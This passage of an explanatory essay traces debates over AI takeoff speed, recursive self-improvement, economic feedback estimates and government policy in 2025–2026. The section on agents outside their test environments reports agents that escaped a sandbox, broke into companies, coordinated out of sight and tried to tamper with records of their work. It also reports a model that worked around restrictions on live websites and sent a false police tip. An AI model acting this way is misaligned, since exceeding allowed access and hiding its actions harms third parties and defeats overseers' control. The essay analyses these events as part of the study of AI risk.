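Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. AI could be another such tool. People would not need to match a system's intelligence to control it, any more than a crane operator needs to match the crane's strength. They could audit it, limit its access to other systems, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

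The crane, like Ng's electric motor, is a weak comparison because it has no plans of its own. But limiting an AI's access doesn't require people to outsmart it. A program without the password to a bank account can't empty the account just by being intelligent. The objection is that it might find the password, since hacking is among the things AI does best.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to Bostrom is that nobody would give a system important powers before it had proved reliable in less important work. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo outlasted less careful rivals. *AI 2027* partly describes why this caution might fail, because Agent-4 has an excellent record and its owners fear losing a race. Companies have also cast some doubt on the expectation by giving agents access to code and web browsers while the agents were still making frequent mistakes.

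Because they are uncertain about AI's future, Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whatever its source. They reject what they call nonproliferation, such as licensing developers or restricting open models, because it is hard to enforce and leaves a few companies as single points of failure. They argue that the best defense against AI-written phishing is in email systems, because an AI developer can't tell whether a marketing email is part of a fraud. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protections, both of which California's SB 53 adopted. Resilience would not help, however, if a mistake were permanent.

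In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger AI arrived, and that a system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that aligning AI with human aims is an unsolved problem, that present systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They disagreed mainly about how likely a system that capable was to arrive within a few years.

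The two groups still differ on what to do in advance. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a later plan from Kokotajlo's team for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this kind of restriction.

### Vance, Sacks and the super PACs

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. OpenBrain's committee faces the same problem in the scenario. The interview shows that AI 2027 had reached the White House, but not that it changed policy. Three months earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not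 win the AI future.

David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, declared on August 9 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days before, to some disappointment. Sacks said people who expected a fast takeoff had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing.

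This is good evidence against the idea that one project would pull far ahead early, and it supports Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. *AI 2027* also overestimated the leader's advantage. But it places the takeoff in 2027, so events up to August 2025 could not have disproved that prediction. Several companies can also accelerate together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) is a version of the story in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain and the danger remains.

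That same month, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up funds of its own. The spending suggests that these companies saw state laws as a serious threat to their business. It doesn't show whether their leaders, including Brockman, who had once feared an "AGI dictatorship," believed the argument for a fast takeoff.

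### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim is that developers grow AI instead of designing it, so they can't choose what it will want. Evolution shaped people to seek high-calorie food, and people invented calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, they argue, training an AI to be helpful might produce a system that wants something only loosely connected with helpfulness, and a superintelligence would pursue that at humanity's expense. They want a worldwide ban that would stop anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

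The book became a New York Times bestseller. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear and alarming, while Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it made no scientific case for its claims. Stronger objections came from people who share some of the concern. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book's comparison of AI training with evolution was weak because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system as it learns, look inside it and change its training. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, complained that the authors now barely argue for a fast takeoff, although their claim that people will get only one try depends on it.

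Collier objects that if AI improves gradually, developers can find odd goals in weaker systems and learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to take over always differs in some important way from one that can, so the first real test still comes with a system that could take over. This is a reason to doubt any safety method, but it does not justify near-certainty that every method will fail, as their book's title asserts.

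### A call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in." The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of American adults said superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built.

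The 2023 pause letter had asked for six months, whereas this statement set no end date and put the burden of proof on the developers. The heads of the leading laboratories, who had signed the one-sentence warning about extinction two years earlier, did not sign this one.

The statement did not define superintelligence precisely enough for a law to enforce. A law could prohibit training runs above a certain size, but nobody knows what size produces a superintelligence. The statement also did not specify how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe without having one to examine. Its preamble listed lost jobs and lost freedoms alongside extinction, so Bannon and Hinton could sign the same text for different reasons.

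## 2025 and 2026: economists estimate the strength of the feedback loop

Kokotajlo and Lifland had relied largely on judgment to estimate how much AI would speed up AI research. In 2025 and 2026, economists tried to estimate it from laboratories' spending, staff numbers and model performance.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a "software intelligence explosion" in a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They argued that once AI had fully automated AI research, progress could keep accelerating without any additional chips, because better software lets the same chips do more research. For example, if an improvement halves the computing power that each automated researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement.

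Progress from this feedback loop accelerates if the return to research is above 1. The return is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation used earlier for chips, it is 1/β, so it was about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy as a whole. Estimates for software fall in between. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several and gives Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4.

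| Field | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Each doubling of efficiency would take about 72% as long as the one before at 1.89, and 15% longer than the one before at 0.83. Most of the ranges include 1, so the historical record is consistent with doublings getting either faster or slower.

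These returns also assume that extra researchers are enough, even without more computing power for experiments. Economists treat this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Suppose each accounts for half the cost of research at the start, and a company then multiplies its researchers without buying chips. Its research effort rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
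|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited researchers could only double the effort.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They conclude that a software-only explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could set one off without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

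They gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because nobody had run an experiment, they looked at how the companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying much more computing power per employee.

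The companies did, and Whitfill and Wu's basic model puts the elasticity at 2.58. Their other model counts experiments instead of computing power. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. Counting experiments gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

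The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Laboratories do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs 10%. A constant error would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes over time. But the assumption rules out any change in the number of large experiments a company could run, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The −0.10 therefore shows little more than a weak relationship between staff numbers and relative prices once training compute is taken into account.

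Other evidence suggests that the benefit of better algorithms also depends on computing power. Tadepalli describes experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contributed only a factor of about 2.6. If future improvements are similar, a company with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent algorithms but gain little from them.

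### From algorithms to capabilities and back

Whitfill and Wu joined the larger group that published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody yet knows how researchers, AI systems and experiments combine to produce better algorithms, so they ask instead for a few elasticities that laboratories could measure directly.

They draw AI development as a diagram of arrows. Better algorithms and more training compute make AI more capable, and more capable AI and human researchers together find better algorithms faster. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Each discovery also directly makes later ones easier or harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if the strength of the loop and this direct effect add up to more than 1.

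In an invented example, algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.8% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.9% faster, so the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Adding a direct effect of 0.1 from earlier discoveries brings the total to 0.82, and progress fizzles out, whereas a direct effect of 0.4 brings it to 1.12, and progress accelerates. This total is the exponent φ from the worked example, split into parts that someone might measure.

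Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. Each doubling of efficiency must then double research effort to keep the process going. This means each point gained must raise research effort by about 15%, continuously compounded.

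The estimate of the actual gain per point compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half. To reach the threshold, research effort would have to double, and the staff would have had to report a gain of nearly twelvefold.

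Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to engineers' work, which is one input to research. If pay is a third of research costs, as one estimate for training models suggests, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain for the staff raises total effort by 59%, or about 3% per point.

Other assumptions push the other way. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Keeping the rest of the calculation the same gives these thresholds:

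| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the highest estimate and the staff's fourfold gain are both accurate, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. With the more cautious figure of 3%, the loop would be too weak at every value in the table. The calculation therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

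The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If AI made the staff 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive over the last six, the average would still be 9%, but the recent figure would be 16%, just above the threshold. So their result is better evidence about 2025 than about the months after the paper appeared.

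### How much AI speeds up AI research

The weakest number in the calculation is the gain in research productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues review most of the available measurements of it.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | About 4 times as productive, by their own estimate |
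| Code merged per engineer per day, reported by Anthropic | About 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| AI compared with people on AI research decisions | AI did better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used by AI for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

Almost all of these figures are rising, but none measures the speed of research. METR's earlier trial with programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. The OpenAI figure measures an input to research, although a company would be unlikely to use scarce chips this way unless it found the results valuable.

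In tests of AI working alone, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimization problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system contributed directly to AI training by finding improvements that cut the training time of the company's language models by 1%. This is a feedback loop, but a small one, like the faster search engine in the reading group's example.

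Laboratories have much better data than they publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how research spending is divided among staff, experiments, data and AI assistants, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best evidence would come from experiments in which a laboratory gave randomly chosen teams better models or more computing power. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

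Companies have a reason to withhold these numbers, because competitors could learn from them. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold. Burtsev (2026) explains in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that test scores are no substitute, because a company with a weak feedback loop can still progress quickly by hiring more people and buying more chips, and one with a loop strong enough to sustain itself can improve slowly at first.

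Burtsev also shows that laboratories could cross the threshold together when none of them has crossed it alone. If two laboratories each have a feedback strength of 0.6 on their own and get another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, the combined strength is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth. Hanson expected leaks of this kind to stop one project from getting far ahead, but even if they do, they may still make the whole industry accelerate.

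### Abilities and numbers

Tadepalli objects to a common simplification in these models, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, it means that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets done with a given amount of computing power.

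An explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to bigger training runs, he gets a return on capability of 3.45, far above the required 1. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

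He then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, compared with 85% of simulations when it was in the fastest fifth.

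If that is right, the most useful warning sign may be how quickly AI at a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to run, rather than how capable the newest AI model is. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Including it could only make an explosion less likely. The model also assumes that people always keep some research tasks, so it does not cover what happens after full automation, and it treats better-than-human judgment about what to study as an ordinary gain in efficiency.

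### Fast progress at a narrow set of tasks

An AI system could become extremely good at improving AI without becoming as good at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that contribute to AI research "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities to improve. It is likely to be strongest where a computer can check answers quickly, as in software, games and much of mathematics. It may be much weaker for work such as running a hospital, where results take months and people disagree about how to measure success.

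The same problem can occur inside AI research. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part free, the run still costs half as much as before, so efficiency can at most double. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve whatever is limiting it.

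A narrow explosion might still spread. For instance, a system trying to raise its test scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in almost every field. Even an explosion that stayed narrow could still do harm, since the skills that improve AI software overlap with those needed to break into computers.

### Why unlimited software might add 2%

The economy has many more tasks that AI cannot yet do than a laboratory has. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much this matters, building on the weak-links models that Jones developed with Aghion. Suppose AI does some set of tasks in unlimited quantity and at no cost, and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of total spending, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

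(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If σ is one half, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software raises output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation for all work that people could do remotely with a computer, which they estimate is a third of the economy.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
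|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

They prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gain from unlimited cognitive work a little under a fifth. The table shows how much the gain depends on that choice. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so people whose work AI takes over do not move to other jobs, and unlimited software does not help anyone automate anything new. It is a good argument against the view that perfect coding agents would by themselves make everyone rich, but it does not set an upper limit on what AI could do over decades.

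### Growth of 2.5%, or infinity by about 2060

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti studied past automation. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at any given task. The gain from automation comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their total factor productivity growth up to 2023, according to the March 2026 draft. Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of all past economic growth to automation in a talk that February, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

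No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each had been in past years. They call this measurement "heroic." If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across all private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep their historical advantage of 3.6 percentage points a year over people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been at a constant growth rate. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people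 always do 3% of them.

The other simulation assumes the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, however, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

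The results differ so much because the two simulations lie on opposite sides of a threshold. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of the feedback that works much like φ, with the threshold at 1. It is 0.95 with the historical record and 2.06 with the record of computers. A simple equation with an exponent of 2.06 and the same starting growth would reach infinity in 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 because weak links slow it down. The 0.95 value is so close to 1 that a modest error in the data could change the result from very slow acceleration to a distant explosion.

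### Replies to Jones and Tonetti

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of their disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints on growth. The Jones and Tonetti draft that Coey discusses projected output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and the estimates have changed since that draft.

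Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the later, faster version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation is too slow. That version has growth of 13% a year by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30%, because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and considers this the most important assumption to challenge. The faster simulation bases its pace of automation on computers that people had to program for each task. The blogger argues that an AI that learns new tasks by itself could spread through the economy faster than any earlier machine, and could do tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to need people for decades, such as negotiating a delicate business deal.

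The evidence so far supports the economists. American growth stayed at about 2% a year through half a century of enormous gains in computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that few people in 1970 would have predicted this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But computers never did most of the work of inventing better computers, so the comparison with past computing is weakest for the case that Good described.

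### An explosion in AI without one in the economy

Jones and Tonetti's simulations do not test a software-only explosion, because they assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy and so is automated at the same pace as farming and nursing. A software-only explosion requires AI research to be automated much earlier. AI could then become superhuman inside a few companies while economic output grew at an ordinary rate, because people would still have to build houses and look after children.

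Conversely, in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, economic growth becomes explosive because AI workers build more AI workers, even if no system ever becomes smarter than a person. A system's ability to deceive its developers also depends on its skills rather than on how many companies have bought it, so economic statistics are a poor guide to whether people are about to lose control of AI.

The two kinds of growth affect each other. Cunningham and colleagues include a slower loop, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for chips and data. If computing power is the bottleneck, even a software explosion may have to wait for revenue, power plants and the consent of people who live near proposed data centers. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

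Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Large economic gains require machines to take over nearly all the weak links, while an attacker has to break only one. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The formula for software shows how lopsided this is. With an elasticity of one half, and software at 2% of the economy, multiplying the supply of software by X changes output from 1 to

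1 / (0.98 + 0.02/X).

However much the amount of working software grows, output rises by only about 2%. But if an attack destroys 90% of it, output falls by 15%, and if it destroys 99%, output falls by two-thirds. These figures overstate the losses beyond the period just after an attack, because people would find substitutes and repair much of the damage in time. A misaligned AI would have the same advantage as a human attacker, and it could attack before machines were able to run the economy.

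## 2026: self-improving AI becomes a question for governments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, warned on June 4, 2026, that AI able to design and build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." A month earlier, Clark had said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to learn about recursive self-improvement before they began hearing about it everywhere.

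Favaro and Clark published some of the coding and productivity figures that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimates, along with results that bear more directly on research. In one regular test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the result does not mean that real training runs would speed up 52-fold.

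In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

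Claude is still weak at deciding what to try next. It chose a better next step than the researcher in 64% of 129 moments, but Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher was about to take a detour. In 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore give a useful second opinion, but a person still has to judge when to ignore it.

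Favaro and Clark expected AI to do most of the work of AI research while people set the direction and judged the results. Code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude wrote code faster than staff could review it. They were least certain about what would happen to human control if AI also took over setting the direction and judging the results. They wrote that the rare misbehavior of today's models might compound as models built their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

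They thought the world should have the option to slow down or pause, and expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argued that a company that stopped alone would only change which company was ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had filed papers for a stock-market listing the week before. In February it had dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. A warning that a company's product may soon build itself also advertises the product, which doesn't make Anthropic's measurements wrong but is a good reason to have outsiders check them.

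### Washington acts on misuse

Two days before the essay appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, security agencies use a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack computers, and the head of the National Security Agency designates the most capable as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press found that a May draft had allowed 90 days. Trump had postponed signing a similar order in May because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

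The order does not create a mandatory license, and it does not mention loss of control or self-improvement. One section directs the attorney general to prosecute anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but it does not cover an AI system that breaks into a company on its own initiative. OpenAI had to report such a break-in seven weeks after the order.

On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and Lawfare reported in October that both models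 had returned on July 1.

The reported reason was that people could misuse the models, not that a model might act by itself. An American company had told officials that researchers knew a way around the models' safeguards, which would give users the hacking abilities that Anthropic had tried to block. In its letter, the department cited its powers over technologies essential to national security and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter, so the public account comes from Anthropic, lawyers and the press.

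The action is still relevant to takeoff speed. Officials got two of the world's most capable models withdrawn late on a Friday night (Fortune, 2026), without waiting for a new law. But they only restricted who could access the models and set no limits on the models' capabilities. A company under such an order could continue automating its research as long as everyone involved was American.

Mayer Brown called several of the department's legal claims unprecedented, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive. In discussing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the Institute for Law & AI urged Congress to replace such improvised powers with proper legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had negotiated the bill for months, and it would override state AI laws. Trahan said the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support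 it, so here too concern about misuse had more influence than fear of an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made proposals. On June 10, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted compulsory tests for loss of control, automated research, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would leave state laws in place unless Congress passed something at least as strict. OpenAI had published a rival plan on June 2. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complained that OpenAI's plan gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on how danger would be measured and by whom.

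### Agents outside their test environments

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to raise their scores on a test of hacking skill.

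In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, took private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

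Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later each described agents exceeding their limits in hacking tests. In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that month that in one case a model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

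These incidents are better evidence about control than the shutdown and blackmail experiments of 2025, because no researcher had set up the situation to test whether a model would misbehave. They also fit the narrower form of instrumental convergence. A high test score is a harmless goal, yet agents pursuing one acquired access they were not supposed to have and tried to hide what they had done. However, OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something, so breaking into the wrong computer was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent whose task didn't involve hacking.

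People found out what the agents had done, and OpenAI could still pause its training, so nobody lost control permanently. For a time nobody restrained the agents because nobody had noticed what they were doing, not because they were too powerful to stop. The incidents are also not evidence of how fast AI will improve, because an agent can escape a badly sealed test environment whether φ is 0.5 or 1.5.

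These incidents don't fit the treacherous turn well. Bostrom expected a dangerous system to behave well until it was strong, but these agents misbehaved while people could still catch them, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages about it. Brooks and Collier had both argued that weaker systems would give developers a chance to learn from mistakes, and these did. But investigators can count only the agents they caught. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most with no known harm outside the companies. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks the models had carried out in total.

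The sponsors of three state laws took the incidents as a reason to act, calling the agents' behavior a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that there was a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

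More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including Sutskever. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an early count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

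The 2023 pause letter came mostly from outside the laboratories and did not describe recursive self-improvement. In the 2026 letter, the people doing the research named automated AI research as the danger. Their request was also easy to accept, because a signatory could think a slowdown unnecessary and still want the means to carry one out. Another letter that month, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), had the support of sixteen Nobel laureates and asked for preparation for AI's effects on the economy.

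Nate Soares of MIRI thought the employees had greatly understated the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve commutes. He also thought better security measures would do little against machines that could improve themselves. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the danger but defended the wording, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

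Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, complained that most of the signatories went back to work and then announced, almost boastfully, that progress was accelerating. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he trained new models, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was right. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

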